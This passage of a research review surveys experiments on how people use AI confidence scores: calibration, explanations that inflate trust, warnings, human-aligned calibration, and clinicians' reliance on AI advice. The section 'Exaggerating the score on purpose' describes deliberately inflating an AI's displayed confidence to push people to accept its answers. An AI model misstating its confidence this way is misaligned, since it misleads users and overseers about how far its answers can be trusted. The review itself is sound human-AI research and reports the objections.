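| A precise description of the piece as well | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus an expression of doubt when the AI's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The excellent results in the third row depended on the researchers knowing the right answers when they placed the doubts. A real system would be in the position of the one in the fourth row, which expressed doubt about some right moves as well as wrong ones. People responded to both. They accepted right moves only 49% of the time when the AI expressed doubt, compared with 87% for the same moves without the doubt. Several of the differences between the second and fourth rows could be due to chance, but nothing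 suggests that the realistic doubts helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. People noticed the warnings, so the main problem was the AI's poor ability to distinguish its right moves from its wrong ones.

The wording of a doubt also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

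One experiment compared showing uncertainty for a whole answer with showing it for the answer's parts. It gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were correct. The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, and the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

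| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

More detailed information about uncertainty did not make people more careful. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words seemed reliable. Scores for each step made people less sure of their own answers, but also less likely to check them. People who saw these scores clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper elsewhere gives much lower click rates for the same group, so the direction of the effect on clicks is more reliable than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest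 that people treated the diagram showing the scores as a substitute for checking.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI's answers. But the scores were not calibrated, and the questions were so hard that some people who searched carefully still got half of them wrong. Better-calibrated scores on easier questions might well have helped. The word-level scores can also mislead, since a word can be improbable only because a synonym would have worked just as well.

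For most annotation, a single confidence score for the whole label is probably sensible, because a label such as "billing" has no steps or parts to score separately. Separate scores become relevant when the model also writes out its reasons, but those reasons can affect how much people believe the label.

### Explanations as a rival signal

An explanation can make an answer seem more likely to be right without giving any evidence that it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Participants saw the model's answers and explanations, but not its internal probabilities.

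People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and were bad at telling which answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their likely errors that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

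In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and whether it said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's estimates rose with each step up in stated certainty, as they should. They also rose with the length of the explanation, and were lowest when the model gave only a statement of certainty. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

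To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted with a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The expert with the complaint letters is better able to improve on answers she doubts, since she labels 95% of the letters correctly without help.

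*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that confidence rose without accuracy improving. People answered questions alone, then after seeing an AI's prediction, and finally after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. When the prediction contradicted their initial answer, the odds that they adopted it were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence they had in that answer.

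In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident in their decisions with or without an explanation, averaging between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. They were slightly more confident when the AI stated high certainty than when it stated low certainty, so a displayed score can still influence people when an explanation accompanies it.

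In the experiment closest to everyday annotation, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (*The Explanation Makes Sense*, 2026) asked 124 people to label short news extracts as politically left, center or right. Participants each labeled three extracts and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation and answered again. Half got one-sentence explanations, and the other half got three bullet points. The reference label was the publisher's political leaning as rated by the website AllSides. This standard is debatable for a single extract, although two trained researchers working independently matched it on 90% and 82% of the extracts.

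Participants' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale after they saw the model's label and explanation. It rose by 0.46 when the label matched the reference and by 0.45 when it didn't, so the increase was unrelated to whether the model was right by that standard. The experiment can't show that the explanations caused the increase, because every participant saw the label and explanation together. It also had no group that answered twice without seeing either, and answering again might raise confidence by itself.

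People changed their labels more often after a detailed explanation (20%) than after a brief one (8%), although confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because the model produced the two kinds of explanation in separate runs and gave different labels to 8 of the 60 extracts. The difference remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those extracts, but it rests on only 51 changed labels.

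Of those 51 changes, 19 were to the reference label, 19 were away from it, and 13 were from one nonmatching label to another. The share of labels that matched the reference therefore stayed at 47%, but agreement among the participants rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agency that judged its labels by how often annotators agree would have recorded an improvement.

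## Experiments on whether calibration changes trust and decisions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's confidence score increases people's trust in the model or helps them judge when to trust it. They asked 72 people from an online job marketplace to predict whether Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and practiced on 20 cases. For each of 40 further cases, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence before choosing.

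Seeing the model's confidence scores made people more selective about relying on it. Those who saw the scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80% and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see them switched at about the same rate regardless of its confidence. The pattern was the same when participants had to hand over a case without seeing the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues call the switching rate "trust", although it measures reliance. In a smaller follow-up with nine people, explanations of the model's predictions had no such effect.

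More selective reliance did not lead to better predictions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the participants' final accuracy was about the same with and without confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. People had usually already reached the same answer when the model's confidence was very high, and their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low.

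Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Someone who always accepted the model's prediction would have been right 75% of the time, so a low score was not a good reason for participants to rely on their own judgment instead. The expert with the complaint letters is in a much better position because she is far more accurate than the model on its least certain labels. The experiment could also have missed a gain of a few points, since it compared only 36 people who saw scores with 36 who didn't.

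This experiment tested the effect of showing people a calibrated score, but it could not isolate the effect of calibration. The model's probabilities already matched its accuracy well, and no group saw miscalibrated ones. People might have been just as selective if every score had been ten points too high. They may also pay less attention to scores in other settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions together with an AI, reports that confidence did not strongly predict when they switched.

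### Scores that are too high or too low on average

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the AI's confidence scores. In the first of two experiments, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People get about 65% of them right without help. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

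Participants practiced on ten photographs, then filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI. They then worked through 30 more photographs, answering each once alone and once after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. They never learned the right answers.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption rate | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
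| 70% (calibrated on average) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

The adoption rate is how often people switched to the AI's answer. The misuse rate reflects switches to wrong answers, and the disuse rate reflects failures to switch to right ones. The disuse rate appears to include photographs on which the person already agreed with the AI, which would explain why it is so high in every group. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

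People's accuracy improved less with either kind of miscalibrated AI. The group with the calibrated AI gained 11.9 points, or about 3.6 more photographs right out of 30, while the other two groups gained about 2 photographs. People with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct answers. People with the overconfident AI accepted more advice, but they rejected correct advice (disuse) at the same rate as the calibrated group, so nearly all the extra advice they accepted must have been wrong. Perhaps people with the calibrated AI were already accepting most of the correct advice that could help them.

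People's trust in the AI's predictions hardly differed between groups, averaging 5.0, 5.2 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale from the least to the most confident AI. Their trust in the scores and in the AI's overall capability didn't differ significantly either. With 42 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about half a point.

People completed the trust questionnaire after ten photographs with no feedback, so they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them. The similar ratings show that people did not detect the miscalibration, but do not show that they would have trusted the AI equally if they had known about it.

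Li and colleagues asked participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and few recognized miscalibration. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most said that their AI was well calibrated.

The groups differed in average confidence, so the experiment gives direct evidence about scores that are consistently too high or too low. But the "calibrated" AI's confidence matched its accuracy only on average. Each score lay within 15 points of that average, and Li and colleagues do not say that answers scored at 80% were right more often than those scored at 60%.

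The design also can't fully separate the effect of calibration from that of moderate confidence. The AI's accuracy was always 70%, so the calibrated group was the one with the middle level of confidence. The results would look the same if people simply do best when an AI sounds moderately sure. An experiment could separate the two explanations only by varying the AI's accuracy as well as its confidence. The best level of confidence may also depend on the task, since Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes a study in which exaggerated confidence helped.

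### Warning people about the scores

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people the same task but told them before the practice photographs whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned after each practice photograph whether their final answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. The table compares the two experiments.

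| AI's average confidence | Trust in predictions, without and with warning | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0 → 4.4 | 30% → 32% | 83% → 80% | 6.5 → 7.0 points |
| 70% | 5.2 → 5.0 | 28% → 29% | 73% → 73% | 11.9 → 12.5 points |
| 80% | 5.2 → 4.4 | 41% → 32% | 73% → 80% | 7.2 → 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, the warning reduced misuse but increased disuse, so accuracy barely changed. With the underconfident AI, the warning changed neither rate significantly. About three-quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly, but the rest did not, even though they had read the correct answer on the screen.

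People who knew that the AI was overconfident seem to have corrected too far. Their adoption rate fell from 70% to 46%, well below the 59% rate among people with a calibrated AI in the same experiment. The wording of the warning may partly explain this. Its example was an AI that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the average confidence score of 80% would have treated the AI much like the underconfident one.

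People using the underconfident AI had read that it was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested. This should have made them accept more of its answers, but their adoption rate rose only from 40% to 45%. They also trusted its predictions less than people who had received no warning did. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

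Every participant in the second experiment received both the warning and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced trust. The comparison also uses two separately recruited samples. Still, the results add to the case for correcting the scores directly instead of leaving annotators to allow for the error, even though Li and Steyvers showed in *Learning to Trust* that people can learn from feedback to allow for it.

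### Recalibrating a real model

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) compared how people responded to real models' scores before and after recalibration, whereas Li and colleagues preset the AI's scores. One model predicted rain in Australia, and the other predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Recalibrating with isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Accuracy barely changed, and isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of calibration.

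In the rain experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw the predicted chance of rain on 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel, from 1 to 5. In the loan experiment, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the prediction, and won or lost up to 10 cents depending on the outcome. After each case, people in both experiments learned the actual outcome and then rated their trust in the model. Each person saw one of five versions of the scores, so each version had only 30 people in the rain experiment and 35 in the loan experiment.

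Recalibration made no significant difference to trust. It also barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. The correlation rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. One version paired the scores with random outcomes, and people trusted it significantly less than the others. Trust ratings can therefore reflect that a model's predictions are worthless, but an average error of six to nine points seems too small for people to notice over 20 cases.

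This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that ten-point errors clearly changed people's decisions, because correlation is a poor measure of that kind of effect. If every predicted chance of rain rose by ten points and everyone became somewhat more likely to cancel, decisions would change while the correlation stayed the same. Nizri and colleagues do not compare how much money people made with calibrated and uncalibrated loan predictions, which would have tested more directly whether calibration improved people's decisions.

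Another version of the scores did change the correlation. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, a value from an earlier survey of Americans. With this value, the formula implies that people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers approximately reversed the formula, so a calibrated 80% appeared on the screen as about 94% and a calibrated 20% as about 13%. People's decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with ordinary calibrated scores, but their trust did not change.

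The correction may work because it matches how people perceive probabilities, or because it spreads the scores out and people respond more consistently to bigger differences. The correction would be risky for annotation, because an expert who accepts any label with a score above 90% would now accept labels that are right only 80% of the time.

### Confidence that points the right way or the wrong way

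Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer with a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about 26%.

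Fregosi and colleagues call the AI calibrated on a puzzle if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. By this definition, the AI was calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven. It had medium confidence on the other five.

| Measure | "Calibrated" puzzles | "Miscalibrated" puzzles |
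|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answer | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Perceived usefulness of the advice (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The difference in usefulness ratings is statistically significant but tiny compared with the difference in accuracy. The ratings depended much more on how sure the AI sounded, at 2.48 when it was highly confident and 1.87 when it was only slightly confident. Even the small difference in the table may partly reflect how many highly confident answers each set of puzzles contained. Participants' ratings were therefore a very poor measure of how much the advice helped them.

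The word "calibrated" is misleading here, because a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. The calibrated model in the complaint-letter example is wrong on 25 of the 500 letters that it scores at 95%, which is exactly the number of errors expected at that score. Fregosi and colleagues' definition still counts the model as miscalibrated on those 25. It might also count the model as miscalibrated on the 120 letters that it labels correctly with 60% confidence.

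The two sets of puzzles differ mainly in discrimination. One set has perfect discrimination, with high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one, while the other has these scores reversed. The usual recalibration methods could not turn the second set into the first, because they don't reverse the order of scores. An agency that recalibrates its model therefore has no reason to expect an improvement from 2 points to 20.

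The measures of bias suggest that people responded to the stated confidence rather than to calibration itself. The index of how readily people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one is 0.46 for miscalibrated puzzles and for high-confidence ones, and 0.14 for calibrated puzzles and for low-confidence ones. The figures match because they describe the same cases, since wrong advice counts as miscalibrated exactly when the AI is highly confident. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, but the results can be explained without this. People followed high-confidence advice and resisted low-confidence advice, which helped them on some puzzles and hurt them on others.

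Every participant also saw both kinds of puzzle from what appeared to be a single AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would come to trust a calibrated AI more than a miscalibrated one. The fixed set of puzzles complicates the comparison too, because some may have been harder than others. The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the AI was right in each set, since people who start at 26% accuracy have much more to gain from right advice than to lose from wrong advice.

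Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, deliberately varied discrimination, which is how well an AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They asked 110 people which of four colors had the most dots in a three-second animation. In each of 100 trials, people answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and then learned the right one. For four of the five groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, but its discrimination ranged from useless to almost perfect across these groups.

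They also derived a formula for how well an ideal person could do. She knows how often the AI is right at each score, and accepts its answer when that exceeds her own accuracy. If she is right with probability c and the AI with probability a, then

final accuracy = c × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (log-odds of c − log-odds of a)/d − d/2. Here d is the distance between the AI's average scores for right and wrong answers, measured on the log-odds scale in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The first part of the formula covers the answers she keeps, and the second covers the right answers she accepts from the AI.

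The third column of the table applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time when working alone, which is the average for participants. Discrimination is again the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | Final accuracy of an ideal person | Final accuracy of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% (chance) | 66% | 67% |
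| 66% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 77% | 78% |

Better discrimination raised participants' final accuracy from 67% to 78% while the AI's own accuracy stayed the same. An AI that was right 55% of the time but had excellent discrimination helped people as much as a 66% accurate one with the same discrimination, and more than the other three AIs did. Participants in the last group slightly exceeded the ideal figure, probably because the formula doesn't account for their 57% accuracy before seeing advice or for their having some idea of which of their own answers were likely to be wrong.

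Calibration doesn't appear in the formula because the ideal person already knows how often the AI is right at each confidence score. Real participants could learn this from 100 rounds of feedback, so the experiment was a favorable test of discrimination. Li and Steyvers don't report ECE for the five AIs, which may also have differed in calibration. Without feedback, people might read the scores as the actual chances of being right, and calibration would then matter more.

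The same reasoning explains why scores did not help in the income experiment. If the AI is more accurate than the person at every score, she should always accept its answer, and discrimination can't improve the result. The formula also assumes that a person's view of her own accuracy is independent of the AI. It may not be, since Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI expressed.

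### Experts who keep their own answers

Most participants in these experiments had no special skill at the task, and many had more to gain from the AI than an expert would. Experts may ignore good advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists marked each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw an AI's answer on the same scale, and could then change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

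| First answer and advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Switched to the right answer in 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (86%) |

The dermatologists were good at resisting bad advice, but they also resisted nearly all the good advice. Their average accuracy rose by only about one point, to 65%, although accepting every answer from the AI would have given 79%. The 10% figure probably understates the AI's influence a little, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" on a malignant lesion would therefore not have counted as switching.

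The AI's displayed confidence did not help the dermatologists choose which advice to accept. Küper and colleagues placed each of the AI's answers at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, which amounts to 75% to 85% confidence. The average confidence matched the AI's accuracy almost exactly, but the scores were unrelated to which answers were right. The study therefore can't show whether dermatologists would follow advice more selectively if the scores were informative.

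Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its correct answers, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers when it was wrong, so a higher trust rating is not always a good sign. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far people moved towards the advice. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less.

Studies of clinicians rarely measure whether their trust is well placed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together in health care. Only 57 explicitly measured trust. Of those, 41 asked people to rate it, 17 observed behavior such as overriding the AI, and 6 measured whether trust matched the AI's performance, with some studies using more than one method. The most common finding, in 28 studies, was higher trust, confidence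 or willingness to use the AI. Strong and colleagues warn against treating such increases as evidence of appropriate reliance.

Not all experts under-rely on AI, either. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians written medical histories from 20 patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis for half of the patients. Ten of the physicians also had to judge whether each list contained the right diagnosis. This group included the right diagnosis among their own suggestions 41.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

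The physicians who answered the extra question believed the AI too readily. They said the list contained the right diagnosis in 87 of the 100 cases where it did, but also in 64 of the 100 where it didn't. They made the right diagnosis more often when they had judged the list correctly (54%) than when they had misjudged it (21%). This difference doesn't show that judging the AI better would have improved their diagnoses, because a physician who recognizes the disease can easily tell whether it is on the list. The physicians saw no confidence scores, so they had to consider the AI's reliability without any new evidence about it.

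## When the expert knows something the model does not

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 60% chance of having a disease, and 120 of them have it. Half of the 200 show a sign that the doctor can see but the model can't. Of the 100 patients with the sign, 90 have the disease, and of the 100 without it, 30 do. The model's score is perfectly calibrated across all 200 patients, but it is 30 points too low for those with the sign and 30 points too high for those without it.

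An annotator is in the same position if she can see the photograph attached to a letter and the model has only the text. The agency could calibrate typed and handwritten letters separately because software can tell them apart, but it can't do this for a difference that only the annotator notices.

If the doctor corrects for this by raising her estimate when she sees the sign and lowering it when she doesn't, her estimates can still be wrong when the model uses more than one score. Suppose it gives another 100 patients a score of 40%, and none of them has the sign.

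| Model's score | Sign | Patients | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Present | 100 | 90 |
| 60% | Absent | 100 | 30 |
| 40% | Absent | 100 | 40 |

Both scores are calibrated, but among patients without the sign, those with the lower score are more likely to be ill. This could happen if the model gives older patients the higher score, and age matters mainly because it makes the sign more common. Once the doctor sees that the sign is absent, the main reason for the higher score no longer applies.

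If treatment is worthwhile above a 35% risk, then among patients without the sign, the doctor should treat those who score 40% but not those who score 60%. A doctor who assumes that a higher score means a higher risk would not do that. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that there are infinitely many situations like this. They call a person rational if higher confidence, her own or the model's, never makes her less inclined to act. Even if the model's scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk, every rational way of using the two can lead to worse decisions than the best possible ones.

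### Aligning scores with the person's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, which they call human-alignment. Let h be the person's confidence that the answer is yes before she sees the model's score, and let b be the model's score for yes. The scores are perfectly aligned if

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

This rule requires that if both the doctor and the model are at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the first group is at least as likely to be ill. The example breaks the rule by 10 points, because the share of patients without the sign who are ill falls from 40% to 30% as the score rises.

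If the scores are perfectly aligned, some rational rule is the best possible one. If violations of alignment never exceed a small number α, some rational rule falls short of the best by an average of at most α times the sum of the benefit of treating an ill patient and one and a half times the harm of treating a healthy one.

Multicalibration is one way to get aligned scores. Here it means making the scores accurate at each level of the person's confidence. The doctor states her confidence first, and the software applies a correction fitted to past cases in which she was equally confident. If her confidence is high when she sees the sign and low when she doesn't, the three groups in the table get scores of 90%, 30% and 40%, a reordering that temperature scaling couldn't produce.

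Multicalibration is sufficient because a corrected score of 40% then means a 40% risk whatever the doctor thought beforehand, so a higher score always means a higher risk. The corrected score already includes the confidence she stated, so she has little reason to adjust it further. This makes the workflow closer to combining her judgment with the model's than to assisting her. To fit the corrections, the agency needs enough reference labels at every level of her confidence.

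Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in existing data from 471 Americans. The participants had dated paintings, recognized cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes from census data, stating their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. People moved further towards an answer when the AI was more confident in it, as the theory assumes. The AI's confidence scores were best aligned on the cities task, the only task on which people with advice discriminated better than the AI alone.

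The results fit the theory only loosely, though. The census task had the worst misalignment, with one violation of 30 points, but people with advice almost matched the AI (79.9% against 80.0% on the measure of discrimination). On the art task, no violation exceeded 6 points, yet people with advice fell nearly 5 points short of the AI. Four tasks that differ in many other ways can't settle the matter, and the paper includes a warning to treat its conclusions with caution.

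### A card game that varies alignment

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, the same researchers, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), then had 703 people guess the color of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, stated their confidence, saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. For each of its scores, one pile had more red cards than the score implied and another had fewer by the same amount.

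The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned version, a pile that was redder than its score implied tended to show too many black cards, so the player's own evidence was misleading. In the two better-aligned versions, the visible cards were either a fair sample or exaggerated how the pile differed from its score, in the right direction. When their first guess was not the best one, players in these two versions were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than players in the poorly aligned version.

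That comparison probably overstates the benefit of aligned scores, because the versions also differed in how misleading the visible cards were. A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its cards were chosen as in the poorly aligned version, but the researchers had multicalibrated the scores using data from 302 other players. The largest violation fell from 20 points to 12, and players made the best final guess about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. More data might have aligned the scores further, but the measured benefit of this correction is small so far.

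Alignment may matter more to people who use a model repeatedly. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how hard it is to learn the best decision rule with and without alignment. If a person has 4 levels of confidence and the model has 12 possible scores, then without alignment she may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only 4 thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence.

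Without alignment, the expert's total loss while learning over T decisions is at least proportional to √(48T) in the worst case. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it at most proportional to √(4T log T). Both results assume that she learns the right answer after every case, which an annotator rarely does.

### Exaggerating the score on purpose

If people don't use calibrated scores well, a developer could change the scores to suit them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did this on the same four kinds of task. They first collected several thousand answers that people gave before and after seeing advice. People changed their answer in only 35% to 56% of cases, depending on the task. They then trained a two-stage model of human behavior on these data to predict whether a person will change their answer after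 seeing advice and, if so, by how much.

They then looked for the change to the AI's confidence that would make people's predicted final answers most accurate:

log-odds of displayed confidence = α × log-odds of original confidence + β

This has the same form as Platt scaling, but the two numbers, α and β, are fitted to people's reactions as well as to the right answers. β sets the lowest confidence that can be displayed, which is 73% when α = 1 and β = 1. With those values, an original 60% becomes 80% and an original 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer stays the same.

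In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, half saw the model's original confidence and half saw an exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved participants' final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. British participants did two of the tasks, and exaggeration raised their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

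The likely reason is that the advice was much more accurate than the people. In the earlier data, people working alone were right about 64% of the paintings, while the advice in the experiment was right about 90%, so anything that made people follow it more often was bound to help. When Li, Yang and colleagues tested an AI that was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than people, its overconfidence made the final answers worse. An exaggerated confidence score would be even riskier for a doctor who can see the sign, since it could lead her to abandon a correct judgment.

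This experiment also provides little evidence about private knowledge. Its "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of participants who had looked at the same paintings and photographs, so the people it advised had no obvious source of information that it lacked.

Vodrahalli and colleagues raise the two main objections to using their own method. The display misstates the AI's confidence and can mislead the user, so they don't recommend it for practical use. They also assume that people's reactions stay the same over time. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions, but people who do get feedback can learn to discount an overconfident score, as the dot experiment in *Learning to Trust* showed. The benefit might then disappear. An agency would also need to keep the original scores to estimate how many unchecked labels are wrong.

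### Percentages and frequencies

People may also fail to benefit from calibration because they don't know what to do with a percentage. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), 50 people without medical training judged whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. They answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Each person saw one of four displays.

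| Display | Example | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | None | 8 of 18 cases |
| Original percentage | 82 | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | 72 | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | Of 100 similar samples, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be | 12 of 21 |

In this study, people were more likely to switch when the AI was more confident only if they saw the frequency display. Neither kind of percentage had this effect, and no display significantly reduced switching to wrong answers. Final accuracy averaged 67%, compared with 53% for people alone and 80% for the AI. These results are less encouraging than the summary by Nalisnick and colleagues, who cite the study as finding that confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

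This is weak evidence against calibration. Only about 12 people saw each display, and the calibrated percentages were on average 8 points lower than the original ones. The frequency wording is also strange, because an AI that always picks the more likely label would call all 100 similar samples benign, not 72 of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a plainer statement such as "right on 72 of 100 cases like this".

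The individual images suggest that people can notice things a model misses. The AI called one cancer benign with an original confidence of 94%, but 86% of participants had already recognized it as cancer. Participants called 59% of all cases cancer, so they were likely to catch missed cancers even without noticing anything the AI had missed. But 74% also correctly judged a benign lesion that the AI called cancer, which a tendency to answer "cancer" can't explain. Showing people the AI's wrong answers lowered their accuracy on those images.

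### Why two calibrated predictions are not enough

A fixed rule might combine the two judgments better than people do. A natural choice is to follow whoever is more confident. In the following example, the doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated.

| Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
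| 20% | 20% | 40 | 10 |

On their own, the doctor and the model are each right for 130 of the 150 patients, or 87%. When they disagree, one estimate is 90% and the other is 20%. The 90% estimate is more confident but always wrong, so following the more confident estimate gives only 120 right answers, or 80%. Averaging the two does no better, because the average is 55%, which still counts as a yes.

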